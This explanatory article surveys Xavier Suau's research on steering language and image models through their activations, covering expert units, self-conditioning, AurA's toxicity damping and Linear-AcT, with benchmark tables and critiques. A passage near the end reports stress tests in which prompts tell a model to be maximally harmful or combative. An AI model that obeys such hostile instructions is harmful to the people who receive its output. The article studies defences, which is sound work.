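# Xavier Suau's work on steering generative models through their activations

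## Xavier Suau's career and the search for expert units

Xavier Suau is a machine learning researcher at Apple who studies how to change what a trained generative model produces by altering its internal activations instead of retraining it. Suau's doctoral thesis at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona, *Human body analysis using depth data* (2013), is about finding heads, tracking hands and recognising gestures in images from cameras that measure distance. UPC's *Xavier Suau* page lists further publications on gestures until 2017. Suau founded Fezoo, a start-up for touchless interaction, with Marcel Alcoverro and Adolfo López, according to UPC's *Gestoos presented by Fezoo*. By 2020 Suau was publishing from Apple, and The Org's *Xavier Suau* page lists the post as Senior Research Scientist, in the Barcelona area. Suau's other research at Apple includes DUET and ParaRNN.

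Suau's work on activations began with a 2020 search for neurons that respond to particular ideas, and grew into a series of methods for steering text and image models. All of it is joint work, so the views below belong to him and his co-authors on each paper.

### Activations, steering and perplexity

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The models in this work are mostly Transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar blocks, each containing thousands of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number, called a weight, and adds up the results to produce its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each input text.

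Fine-tuning trains the weights further on data chosen to produce a desired behaviour, such as polite replies. Activation steering skips this training. The researcher finds how the activations differ when an idea is present, then changes them by a fixed or learned rule to make that idea more or less likely in the output.

Both approaches can damage a model. The usual check is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens it is

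exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity of 8 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If steering raises the perplexity of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, it has made the model worse at ordinary language.

### Why steer instead of fine-tuning

*Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2022) argues for steering a model through its activations because existing ways to constrain what a model writes needed either expensive retraining or additional parameters. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the steering method AurA, adds that gathering suitable data is expensive and that an extra round of training may harm the model's other abilities. It also points out that fine-tuning produces a single model, which can fit only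 one set of safety guidelines, although different communities may want different ones.

The argument about guidelines is also about resources. A company could fine-tune a separate model for each community, but each would need new data and a new training run. With steering, a new concept requires only a new set of example sentences and a pass over them. The argument about side effects favors steering less clearly, because steering has side effects too, and experiments have to show whether they are smaller.

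Instructions in the prompt require even fewer resources. But Suau and colleagues argue that users can bypass these instructions with adversarial prompts, and that the instructions may raise perplexity and lower performance on other tasks.

Suau and colleagues want to reduce toxic language and social bias, which models pick up from their training data. AurA could in theory suppress any concept that a set of sentences can represent, and they warn that it could eventually lead to censorship tools. The mathematics is the same for a list of insults as for a list of sentences about a political party. They add that steering is no reason to give up on cleaner training data.

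### How the 2020 paper finds expert units

Steering a model through individual neurons requires knowing which neurons to change. In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) looked for these neurons by testing every neuron against every concept. They took the idea from research on image networks, where other groups had found that single filters respond to specific objects even though nobody had labelled those objects during training. Researchers can mark the pixels that belong to a chair in an image, but they cannot outline a concept in text this way, so they defined each concept by a set of sentences that contain it and a set that do not.

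Their dataset has 1,641 concepts drawn from OneSec, a collection of sentences that each have one keyword tagged with its meaning in WordNet. WordNet is a lexical database that lists the separate senses of English words. Each concept has 100 to 1,000 positive sentences and 100 to 1,000 negative ones. For 1,344 "sense" concepts, the positive sentences contain a word in one particular sense and the negative sentences don't contain the word. For the other 297, called "homograph" concepts, the negative sentences contain the same word with a different meaning, such as "note" in music when the positive sentences use "note" to mean a reminder.

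To find expert units, Suau and his co-authors feed each sentence for a concept through the model and record every neuron's activation at each token. They keep only each neuron's highest activation, so a sentence yields one number per neuron regardless of its length. They then measure how well each neuron's maxima separate the positive sentences from the negative ones, using the neuron itself as the classifier instead of training one. The neuron's score is its average precision (AP).

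AP combines precision and recall. Suppose the table shows a neuron's maximum activation on each of six sentences, three of which are about birds. As we go down the table from the highest activation, precision is the share of sentences so far that are about birds, and recall is the share of all the bird sentences found so far.

| Maximum activation | About birds? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
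|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 0.8 | yes | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | no | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | yes | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| 0.2 | no | 3/5 | 3/3 |
| 0.1 | no | 3/6 | 3/3 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here it equals the average precision at the three rows marked "yes", which is (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 3, or about 0.92. A neuron that ranked every bird sentence above every other sentence would score 1. With large samples, a neuron unrelated to birds would score about 0.5, because half the sentences are about birds. This chance level changes with the proportion of bird sentences.

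In GPT2-L, an OpenAI text generator with 774 million parameters, Suau and his colleagues examined 414,720 units. These were the outputs of four linear layers in each of the model's 36 blocks. The four layers in a block have 9 × 1,280 outputs in total, where 1,280 is the number of values the model uses to represent a token. Scoring every unit on 1,641 concepts gives about 680 million AP scores. With so many candidates, the best score for a concept will slightly overstate how well its neuron detects that concept, but an unrelated neuron is very unlikely to reach 0.95 by chance on a set with at least 100 positive sentences.

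### What the expert units respond to

Suau and colleagues found that good detectors exist but are rare. In RoBERTa-L, a model built for analysing text, the median sense concept had 7 units with an average precision (AP) of at least 0.95, out of 221,184 examined. Most concepts had fewer than 50 such units. In GPT2-L, layers in the early blocks had more of these detectors than layers in the later blocks.

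It is harder to tell whether such a unit responds to a concept or only to a word. For a sense concept, every positive sentence contains the keyword and no negative sentence does, so a neuron that fired only at the string "chair" would get a perfect score. Homograph concepts rule this out, and the results for them are much weaker. At an AP threshold of 0.985, none of the ten models tested had an expert for more than 17 of the 297 homographs. Even at the stricter threshold of 0.997, the best model had experts for 240 of the 1,344 senses. The positions of the experts also suggest that some may respond only to words, since the early blocks are closest to the raw words and held few homograph experts. The authors suggest that homographs may need a group of units working together, but they did not test this.

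Some evidence suggests that the units respond to meaning and not only to particular words. Suau and his colleagues also compared the top 1% of units for each concept, dividing the number of units that two concepts share by the number that appear in either set. Among the other sense concepts in RoBERTa-L, "chair" as a seat overlapped most with "table" (0.458), "bed" (0.361) and "cup" (0.341), while "chair" as a professorship overlapped most with "fellow" (0.371), "director" (0.297) and "administration" (0.243). Units that detected only the word would not produce such different lists for its two senses. The labels are rough, though. WordNet defines this "fellow" as a friend and companion, which is an odd match for a professor, and Suau and his colleagues acknowledge inconsistencies in the source data. The top 1% of units as a whole seems to carry information about meaning, but the sense concepts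 cannot show whether the few highest-ranked units do.

### Do expert units predict benchmark scores?

The 2020 paper claims that counting experts shows how good a model is. Suau and colleagues define a model's concept expertise as the percentage of concepts for which at least one unit reaches a threshold AP, written γ. They compared it with published results on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. They measured agreement with r², the squared correlation, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 when they lie exactly on a line. Averaged over the tasks, r² was 0.833 for concept expertise and 0.408 for model size. Results on one task correlated with results on the others at 0.826, so concept expertise predicted task results about as well as another benchmark would. Measuring it required no fine-tuning,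 and they estimated that running the whole dataset through BERT-B, a small model, would take about six hours on a single graphics processor.

The evidence for the figure of 0.833 is weaker than it appears. The authors chose the γ that maximized the average r², which gave 0.997 for senses and 0.985 for homographs. They checked this choice by splitting the tasks at random into two groups, and found nearly the same γ in each. But the same few models appear in both groups, and a model that does well on one of these tasks tends to do well on the rest. The check therefore shows that γ carries over to other tasks but gives no evidence about other models.

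And the models are very few. The authors measured expertise in ten, but only five had published results that they could use, and some tasks had four. The SQuAD 2.0 correlation rests on three. None of the five is a GPT-2 model, so the claim has no direct support for the text generators that the later steering work is about. These are the five, with their overall GLUE scores:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Concept expertise | GLUE score |
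|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66 | 4.02% | 76.8 |
| BERT-B | 110 | 1.89% | 78.3 |
| BERT-L | 330 | 7.19% | 80.5 |
| RoBERTa-L | 355 | 12.92% | 88.5 |
| XLM | 667 | 8.59% | 83.1 |

Across all five models, r² with the GLUE score is 0.892 for expertise and 0.361 for size. Removing RoBERTa-L reverses the ranking, with r² at about 0.72 for expertise and 0.96 for size.

RoBERTa-L is still informative. It has almost twice the expertise of BERT-L and better scores, and size cannot account for those scores because the two models are about equally large and differ mainly in training procedure and data. DistilBERT is a counterexample, with twice the expertise of BERT-B but a lower GLUE score. The data support a hunch that better training leaves a model with more single-neuron detectors. Using the count to rank models, as Suau and his co-authors propose, would require a test on models that were not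 used to choose γ.

### Expert units and human concepts

In *ExpertLens*, a later group at Apple that did not include Suau (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) used the same search to test whether a model's expert units group concepts as people do. Two concepts that share many experts are in effect similar for the model, and researchers can compare this overlap with people's ratings of how similar the concepts are. The group used Pythia, a family of open models in several sizes, with downloadable snapshots from different points in training.

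In an earlier version of the study, *ExpertLens* (2025), expert units matched human judgements almost as closely as people agreed with each other. They did significantly better than word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. In the final version, Fedzechkina and colleagues report that expert units matched human judgements as closely as people agreed with each other. They also report that expert units did better than features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to break a model's activations into separate parts.

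The experts also reflected categories. Those for "animal" overlapped with those for particular animals, and the pattern vanished when the researchers assigned members to categories at random. The experts for "dog" and "cat" overlapped more with each other than with those for "animal". The structure was clearer in some domains than in others.

These results strengthen the case that sets of expert units reflect meaning, because mere keyword detectors would not be expected to track human judgements of similarity. *ExpertLens* finds more experts in the deeper layers with a loose cut-off of 0.5, but more in the earlier layers with a strict cut-off of 0.9, as in 2020. The most selective detectors may well be those nearest to individual words, with the broader semantic structure spread over many weaker units in deeper layers.

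The study gives little support to using experts as a measure of a model's quality. Larger Pythia models had more experts per concept, but size made little difference to the match with human ratings, and even a model with 70 million parameters did well. The authors suspect that rating the similarity of two everyday things may be too easy to separate the models, since the relevant structure began to appear around step 4,000 of 143,000 in training.

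The researchers only observed the experts. They considered switching on the units that "animal" and "dog" share to see what the model would write, but decided against it because the result would depend on how many units they activated. Suau and colleagues had tried a simpler version of that experiment in 2020, when they forced the top experts for a single concept to be active while GPT2-L generated text.

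## Raising and damping expert units: self-conditioning and AurA

A unit can detect a concept in the input without affecting what the model writes. In their 2022 paper on self-conditioning, Suau and colleagues developed a steering method from the 2020 experiment of forcing expert units, and tested how much the method changes the output.

### The formula behind self-conditioning

Suppose we want a model to write about a concept c, such as birds. Let x be a text, and let y = c mean that the text contains the concept. Then

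p(x | y = c) ∝ p(y = c | x) · p(x).

This is Bayes' rule without its constant (∝ means "is proportional to"). The factor p(x) is the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to the text, so it is high for fluent text on any subject. The factor p(y = c | x) is the probability that the text contains the concept, which a classifier estimates. The product is high only for text that is both fluent and about birds. Geoffrey Hinton named this kind of combination a "product of experts" in 1999. The experts in that phrase are the two factors, not single neurons.

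Earlier methods used a classifier outside the model. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a second network to predict whether a topic will come up later in the text, and adjusts the next token's probabilities accordingly. PPLM, by Dathathri and colleagues, uses a classifier's gradients to shift the model's activations during generation. A variant, PPLM-BoW, replaces the classifier with a list of words (a "bag of words").

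Suau and colleagues hypothesised that the model already contains the first factor in its expert units. A model has to detect that an article is about football to continue it with more football, so the units that detect a concept in the input should also promote it in the output. The formula motivates the method but doesn't specify which units to change or by how much.

### Forcing the top units

The intervention has three steps:

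1. Rank all units by their AP for the concept.
2. For each of the top k units, take its highest activation in each positive sentence and average these maxima.
3. While the model generates, replace the output of each of the k units with its average, whatever the prompt is.

The only setting is k. The averages come from each sentence's peak, so the intervention holds a unit at a level it would normally reach only briefly. Suau and colleagues estimated that finding the experts for one concept in GPT2 took about 37 seconds on a GPU, compared with 15 minutes for one round of fine-tuning on 40,000 sentences.

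They steered GPT2-L towards "bird" from the opening "Once upon a time":

| Units forced (k) | What the model wrote next |
|---|---|
| 0 | A friend who used to teach high school English |
| 40 | Valuable treasures, then a horse |
| 60 | "an invasion of house sparrows" |
| 80 | Ancestors who "rode about on chicken-like air wings" |
| 200 | "bird, bird bird bird bird bird" |

The 200 units are 0.048% of those examined. Increasing k strengthens the formula's first factor, but if k is too large, the second factor, fluency, deteriorates.

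Other examples suggest that steering can follow a word's meaning. With the experts for "lead" as a metal, the model generated text about nickel, zinc and copper, and with those for "lead" as an advantage in a race, it generated text about someone starting at the front. But a concept without good detectors is hard to induce this way. Steering failed for "work", whose best unit had an AP of only 0.85. The text was already barely coherent at k = 40, and at k = 100 it was mostly the word "work".

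These samples were selected, but a more systematic check compared the top 30 units with later groups of 30 in the ranking and with random groups. For "The nurse said that", the top 30 units for "man" gave the highest probability of "he", and for "The doctor said that", the top 30 for "woman" gave the highest probability of "she". The effect generally shrank further down the ranking, although some groups around rank 100 had a larger effect than those ranked just above them. So units with high AP do influence the output, but AP is an imperfect guide to which ones influence it most.

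### The gender experiment

The main experiment used GPT2-M, which has 345 million parameters. Suau and colleagues combined 61 occupations with 17 templates to make 1,037 contexts, such as "The warrior desired that". For each context and each value of k, they generated 100 continuations and counted the pronouns. They looked for the parity point, where "she" or "her" is as likely as "he" or "his".

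All the contexts reached parity. The median number of units was about 15 when the researchers induced the concept "woman" and about 4 for "man". They then measured the fluency of the generated sentences by their perplexity under an older model, GPT, so these figures are not comparable with perplexity on Wikipedia.

| Median perplexity at parity | Inducing "woman" | Inducing "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioning | 69.5 | 64.6 |
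| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM-BoW | 288.2 | 262.5 |

The comparison probably makes self-conditioning look better than it is. FUDGE and PPLM-BoW were given a single word, "woman" or "man", to describe the concept, while self-conditioning learns a concept from at least a hundred example sentences. Suau and colleagues expect that a richer word list could improve the other two methods, but say it is unclear how to choose one. FUDGE also has the advantage that one trained discriminator works with any model that splits text into the same tokens, while expert units have to be found again for each model.

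The number of units needed for parity, k, correlated with the model's initial bias (−0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man"). Nearly all the contexts that needed more than 20 units for "man" were about nurses, and those that needed more than 20 for "woman" included warriors and priests. This makes k a rough gauge of bias, but it also means no single k suits every occupation, because a value high enough for "warrior" would push milder cases past parity.

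Pronoun parity measures only the pronouns, so the rest of a sentence can still contain stereotypes. Among the continuations at parity, the female warrior desired "that she could be with her lover" and "that she may be able to bear children". The count also doesn't distinguish whom a pronoun refers to, so "he" after "The nurse said that" could be a patient.

All of these experiments add a concept. Suau and colleagues also tried to remove concepts by setting the expert units to zero, but they report, without giving figures, that this did not work. They left the suppression of concepts such as aggressive language to future work.

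### Zeroing and damping toxic units

The 2024 paper *Whispering Experts* addresses that failure, with toxic language as the concept to suppress. Suau and colleagues represented toxicity with 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a collection of labelled Wikipedia comments. They scored each unit by AUROC instead of AP. AUROC is the probability that a random toxic sentence activates the unit more than a random non-toxic one. Unlike AP, it is 0.5 for any unit that does no better than chance, regardless of the proportion of toxic sentences.

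To measure toxicity, they sampled 5,000 of the 99,000 sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts and had the model continue each one 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. The score is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic, so a score of 0.38 does not mean that 38% of the text is toxic.

Suau and colleagues measured toxicity with a classifier based on RoBERTa instead of Google's Perspective API, which the benchmark originally used, because Google can change that service without notice. The two agreed substantially (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the classifier was trained on Jigsaw data, which was also the source of the sentences used to find the expert units. The method and the classifier may therefore reflect the same narrow definition of toxicity, which makes the human evaluation more important.

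The researchers compared three ways to turn units down. Zeroing silences them. Uniform damping multiplies their activations by the same factor α. AurA, short for "AUROC adaptation", gives each unit its own factor. On MPT-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Method | Units changed | Toxicity | Wikipedia perplexity (5.98 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | All with AUROC above 0.5 | – | Over 1,000 |
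| Zeroing | Best k | 1.1× lower | +0.06 |
| Uniform damping | All with AUROC above 0.5 | – | Over 1,000 |
| Uniform damping, α = 0.5 | Best k | 2.3× lower | +0.92 |
| AurA | All with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8× lower | +0.34 |

Zeroing can reduce toxicity, but only if the number of units is chosen carefully. Zeroing more than about 2,000 units made MPT-7B more toxic and less fluent. Uniform damping preserves some of the signal, so it can be applied to more units, but it requires a search over both k and α for each model. Damping random units instead raised perplexity and hardly changed toxicity. This control is the paper's best evidence that the selected units help produce toxic text.

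### How AurA sets its factor

AurA first rescales AUROC so that chance becomes 0 and perfect detection becomes 1. This rescaled value is the Gini coefficient, 2(AUROC − 0.5). Subtracting it from 1 gives the factor:

α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5).

| AUROC | Gini coefficient | α | An activation of 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Units at or below 0.5 keep their activations. In the models tested, the lowest factors were between about 0.2 and 0.3, so AurA didn't silence any unit completely. Most units above 0.5 are only slightly above it and hardly change, so AurA can act on all of them without the collapse that zeroing causes.

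Suau and colleagues accurately call AurA free of model-dependent hyperparameters, although the straight-line formula and the example sentences are still choices. The formula also assumes that shrinking an activation makes it less toxic. This can fail because AurA scales a neuron's output before the next non-linear step, when it can be negative. If a neuron typically outputs −2 for toxic sentences and −5 for others, multiplying by 0.5 moves the non-toxic value to −2.5, closer to the value typical of toxic sentences.

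### A permanent change to the weights

A layer computes z = Wx + b, where x is its input, W its table of weights and b a list of constants. Each neuron has one row of W and one entry of b. Multiplying both by α multiplies the neuron's output by α, because α(wx + b) = (αw)x + αb. A developer can therefore apply AurA once, save the new weights and run the model as usual, with no extra computation.

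AurA only partly fits the label "inference-time", which researchers give to methods that act while a model is running. It can work that way, but once its changes are folded into the weights, the edited model runs without any intervention. This still differs from fine-tuning, because a formula sets the new weights.

In *SGM*, Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) applied the same factor to models that read both images and text, but put it in a removable module instead of changing the weights. They report that it cut the average rate of harmful responses from 45.0% to 4.5%. An operator can remove the module to turn steering off, while folding the factor into the weights suits a developer who wants to ship one model with the change built in.

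### AurA's results on toxicity

Suau and colleagues tested AurA on seven open models released between 2019 and 2023, with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters. These models are now several generations old, so the results may not carry over to current systems. For zeroing, the researchers searched for the k that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by less than 2.

| Model | Toxicity before | Tuned zeroing | AurA | Perplexity change, zeroing | Perplexity change, AurA |
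|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | −0.17 | −0.96 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | −0.01 | +0.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | −0.01 | +0.24 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | +0.06 | +0.34 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| Llama-v2 (7B) | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | +1.94 | +1.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | +0.54 | +0.72 |

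AurA lowered toxicity by a factor of 2.2 on Mistral-7B and 2.1 on Falcon-7B. The reduction was smaller when the opening was already toxic. On Falcon-7B, it was 1.4× for toxic openings and 3.3× for non-toxic ones. On GPT2-XL, AurA also did better than DExperts, which steers a model's output with two fine-tuned copies of GPT2, one trained on hateful text and one on other text. DExperts reduced toxicity by 1.2× and raised perplexity by 1.48. This comparison covers only one method that uses fine-tuning, on one old model, and doesn't show how AurA would compare with fine-tuning the model itself.

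Suau and colleagues write that AurA reduces toxicity the most overall, but in their own results tuned zeroing did better on two models. It reduced toxicity by 3.7× on Mistral-7B and by 2.9× on Llama-v2, where AurA reduced it by 1.7×. They argue that AurA needs no tuning, behaves consistently across models and preserves their abilities, whereas zeroing lowered Llama-v2's scores on common-sense tests by about 4 points.

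The reply is stronger for Llama-v2 than for Mistral-7B. On Mistral-7B, zeroing also raised perplexity less than AurA did, and the common-sense averages were almost equal (56.9 and 57.2), so AurA's remaining advantage there is that it needs no search. Even on Llama-v2, the search rule may have exaggerated the damage from zeroing, since it favoured the strongest zeroing under the perplexity limit. A milder setting might have done less. Suau and colleagues suspect that the exceptions are related to SwiGLU, a newer design for the layers they steer, but they did not test this.

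### Effects on knowledge and coherence

The common-sense score averages five tests. AurA lowered it by 2.4 points on Falcon-7B and by about 1 point on the two MPT models, and left it nearly unchanged on the other models. The loss was much larger on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where Falcon-7B fell from 38.2% to 22.7% and MPT-7B from 27.5% to 18.1%. Gains on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods, offset part of that loss in the average.

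Suau and colleagues traced some of the loss to longer answers. When asked where baseball's Orioles come from, the original model answered "Baltimore", while the steered model answered in a full sentence, which the exact-match rule marks as wrong. Accepting such answers reduces Falcon-7B's drop from 15.5 points to about 9, which is still nearly a quarter of its original score.

For the human evaluation, the researchers took 100 prompts and generated continuations from all seven models with and without AurA. Five people compared each pair. On average, they found the AurA version less toxic in 35% of cases, the original less toxic in 14%, and no difference in the rest. The researchers describe the AurA text as about half as toxic, but the annotators judged only which text was less toxic, not by how much.

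They also judged coherence, and here AurA did worse. They found the original more coherent in 32% of cases and the AurA version in 14%. For Llama-v2 the figures were 50% and 7%, and for Mistral-7B 39% and 10%. Readers noticed a difference in Mistral-7B's text even though its perplexity on Wikipedia rose by only 0.72.

### Helpful and hostile instructions

Developers can also ask a model to be polite. The researchers tested this on Falcon-7B-instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, by placing different instructions before each prompt. Eleven helpful instructions reduced toxicity by an average of 1.28×, and adding AurA raised the reduction to 2.35×. Most of the combined effect came from AurA, which achieved 2.2× alone. With three of the eleven instructions, the steered model was more toxic than with no instruction.

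The hostile instructions were a harder test, with toxicity averaging 0.65 without AurA and 0.35 with it across twelve instructions, compared with 0.385 for the original model without instructions. AurA brought toxicity below that original level in ten of the twelve cases. The two exceptions were instructions to write text that was as harmful and unethical as possible, where toxicity fell only from 0.86 to 0.61, and to write in the voice of a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", where it fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Suau and colleagues point out that the Jigsaw comments may not capture being unethical or foolish. AurA therefore offers some protection against hostile instructions, but only for the kind of toxicity in its examples. The test also used fixed instructions, and nobody tried to write new ones to defeat AurA.

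### Later tests by other groups

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) retested AurA in *Redefining Experts*. On Llama-2 it cut toxicity by 67% but raised perplexity from 6.2 to 19.3, whereas Suau and colleagues had measured an increase of only about 2. On Mistral it cut toxicity by only 32% and raised perplexity by 2. Zeroing units raised perplexity enormously on every model, but this does not contradict the earlier results, because Shaik and colleagues appear to have zeroed units without searching for a good k.

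Their main objection is that a neuron that detects toxicity does not necessarily generate it, so AurA may damage a model's ability to recognise toxic text. Their alternative, EigenShift, splits the model's final layer into separate directions and weakens those that are most active when the model produces toxic words. On Llama-2 it cut toxicity by 57% and raised perplexity only to 9.8. The random-unit control in *Whispering Experts* shows that detectors do affect generation, at least as a group. The control doesn't rule out other functions, and the losses in coherence and factual recall suggest that many detectors have them.

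*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It compares halving a neuron's activation at all times with halving it only within the range of values associated with the target concept. Across 14 classes, halving the activation at all times raised perplexity by 2.9 to 3.7 and reduced the model's accuracy on other concepts more than range-limited halving did. The test used uniform damping, so it does not measure AurA directly, but AurA also applies one factor to a neuron at every activation level.

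## Linear-AcT: moving activations with optimal transport

AurA can only pull a neuron's activation towards zero, so it can suppress concepts but not add them. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, introduced a method that does both in language and image models. They call the general approach Activation Transport (AcT) and its practical form Linear-AcT. Pau Rodríguez led the work, and Suau is its last author.

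### The trouble with adding a constant

Most steering methods from other groups add a fixed vector to a layer's activations, shifting each neuron by a constant. ActAdd, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and multiplies it by a chosen strength. CAA (contrastive activation addition), by Rimsky and colleagues, averages these differences over many pairs of prompts. ITI, from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), shifts activations along a direction associated with factually correct statements. The ITI-C version gets this direction from a linear classifier trained to separate two sets of sentences.

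Adding a constant shifts every activation by the same amount. If a neuron's activations vary more in one set of sentences than in the other, some of the shifted values can fall outside the range that occurred in training, and later layers may respond unpredictably. Rodríguez and colleagues compared toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and found that the spread of activations differs between the two sets.

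They also object that the strength has no natural scale. In their toxicity tests on Gemma2-2B, the best strength for ITI-C was 8 in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, but 1 in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. In the attention layers of Meta's Llama3-8B it was 3. Some of the strengths they tried more than halved a model's score on a general knowledge test.

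### Earlier methods as straight lines

To compare the methods, Rodríguez and colleagues write each one as a linear map, ωa + β, where a is a neuron's activation before steering. The neuron's mean activation is m_a on the source sentences and m_b on the target sentences.

| Method | ω | β |
|---|---|---|
| Self-conditioning | 0 | m_b |
| AurA | 1 − Gini coefficient | 0 |
| ActAdd | 1 | λ × difference between two prompts |
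| CAA | 1 | λ(m_b − m_a) |
| ITI-C | 1 | λ × classifier's direction |

In this common form, AurA's line always passes through zero, wherever the non-toxic activations lie, so it can move negative activations the wrong way. The vector methods can move activations in either direction but cannot change their spread. Linear-AcT fits both ω and β to the data.

### Matching sorted values

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The researchers run the source and target sentences through the model and average each neuron's activation over the tokens of each sentence, whereas self-conditioning and AurA took the maximum. This gives each neuron one list of numbers for the source sentences and one for the target sentences. They then sort both lists and match the smallest source value with the smallest target value, the second smallest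 with the second smallest, and so on.

Matching source and target activations in sorted order minimizes transport costs such as total squared distance. For example, moving 0 to 3 and 1 to 5 gives 9 + 16 = 25, while moving 0 to 5 and 1 to 3 gives 25 + 4 = 29. Because Linear-AcT matches the activations itself, the source and target sentences don't have to come in pairs.

The exact map sends an activation at the 90th percentile of the source to the 90th percentile of the target, and likewise for every other percentile. Storing that whole curve for each neuron would take too much memory, so Linear-AcT fits a straight line to the matched values by least squares. With a(i) and b(i) as the i-th smallest source and target values, the solution is

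ω = Σ (a(i) − m_a)(b(i) − m_b) / Σ (a(i) − m_a)²

β = m_b − ω·m_a.

If the source activations are 0, 1 and 2 and the target activations are 3, 5 and 7, their means are 1 and 5. The numerator of ω is (−1)(−2) + 0 + (1)(2) = 4 and its denominator is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so ω = 2 and β = 5 − (2)(1) = 3.

| Source | Target | Linear-AcT (2a + 3) | Mean shift (a + 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
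| 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The mean shift gets the centre right but leaves the values too close together. In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) printed the target's squared deviations in the denominator of ω. That formula would give 4/8 = 0.5 here and squeeze the activations together when they should spread out. The conference version has the correct formula.

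The match in the example is exact only because the pairs formed from the two sorted lists lie on a line. In general, ω is the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's, multiplied by the correlation between the sorted lists. When the two distributions have different shapes, this correlation is below 1, and the steered activations are slightly less spread out than the target.

A mean shift is also the optimal transport map between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with equal covariances, as *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) and *One Vector or Many?* (2026) both point out. Rodríguez and colleagues call their version of the mean shift Mean-AcT. Comparing it with Linear-AcT shows whether rescaling by ω is useful.

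### From one neuron to a whole model

Because the line is fitted to only a few hundred sentences, it is least reliable at the extremes. When removing a concept, Linear-AcT therefore changes an activation only if it lies between the smallest and largest source values. In the example, an activation of 2 would become 7, but one of 2.1 would stay at 2.1. Despite this jump, the restriction raised perplexity less on Gemma2-2B than steering every activation did. When adding a concept, the method applies the line to every activation.

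Changing one layer alters the input to the next, so the researchers fit the maps for the first layer, run the sentences again with those maps in place, fit the second layer to the new activations, and so on through the model. On Gemma2-2B, this reduced toxicity only slightly, to 0.56% from the 0.65% they got by fitting all layers at once, and the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. LinEAS, the group's next method, trains the maps for all layers jointly.

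The strength λ mixes the original activation with the transported one:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β).

At λ = 0.5, the activations 0, 1 and 2 from the example become 1.5, 3 and 4.5. At λ = 1, activations in any model or layer match the target as closely as a linear map allows. λ describes only the activations, so a concept will not necessarily appear in half the outputs at λ = 0.5.

This bounded scale is hardly an advantage over CAA, although Rodríguez and colleagues present it as one over all the vector methods. For a mean shift, the formula reduces to a + λ(m_b − m_a), which is exactly CAA's map, so CAA also has a natural full strength at λ = 1. The claimed advantage holds better against ActAdd and ITI-C, because their vectors are not the difference between the two means.

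Linear-AcT takes little memory and compute to run. It stores two numbers per neuron, or 0.91 megabytes for the 52 normalisation layers the researchers steered in Gemma2-2B. With a fixed λ, a developer can fold the linear map into the weights of a preceding linear layer, as with AurA. This works only if the map applies to every activation, so it can't be combined with the range limit the researchers use for removing concepts.

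### Toxicity

For the toxicity test, the researchers gave each model 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts and counted the continuations that a classifier marked as toxic. The percentages are far lower than in the AurA paper, which counted an opening as toxic if any of its 25 continuations was toxic. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic and professional subjects. For each method, they reported the layers and strength that reduced toxicity most while raising Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1.

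| Method | Toxicity, Gemma2-2B | MMLU change | Toxicity, Llama3-8B | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.17% | – | 5.80% | – |
| ActAdd | 3.96% (1.1× lower) | −0.1 | 5.57% (1.0×) | +0.2 |
| AurA | 2.12% (2.0×) | −0.1 | 1.90% (3.1×) | +0.2 |
| ITI-C | 0.74% (5.6×) | −0.5 | 1.60% (3.6×) | −0.6 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54% (7.7×) | −1.5 | 1.38% (4.2×) | −0.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56% (7.5×) | −1.8 | 1.35% (4.3×) | −0.8 |

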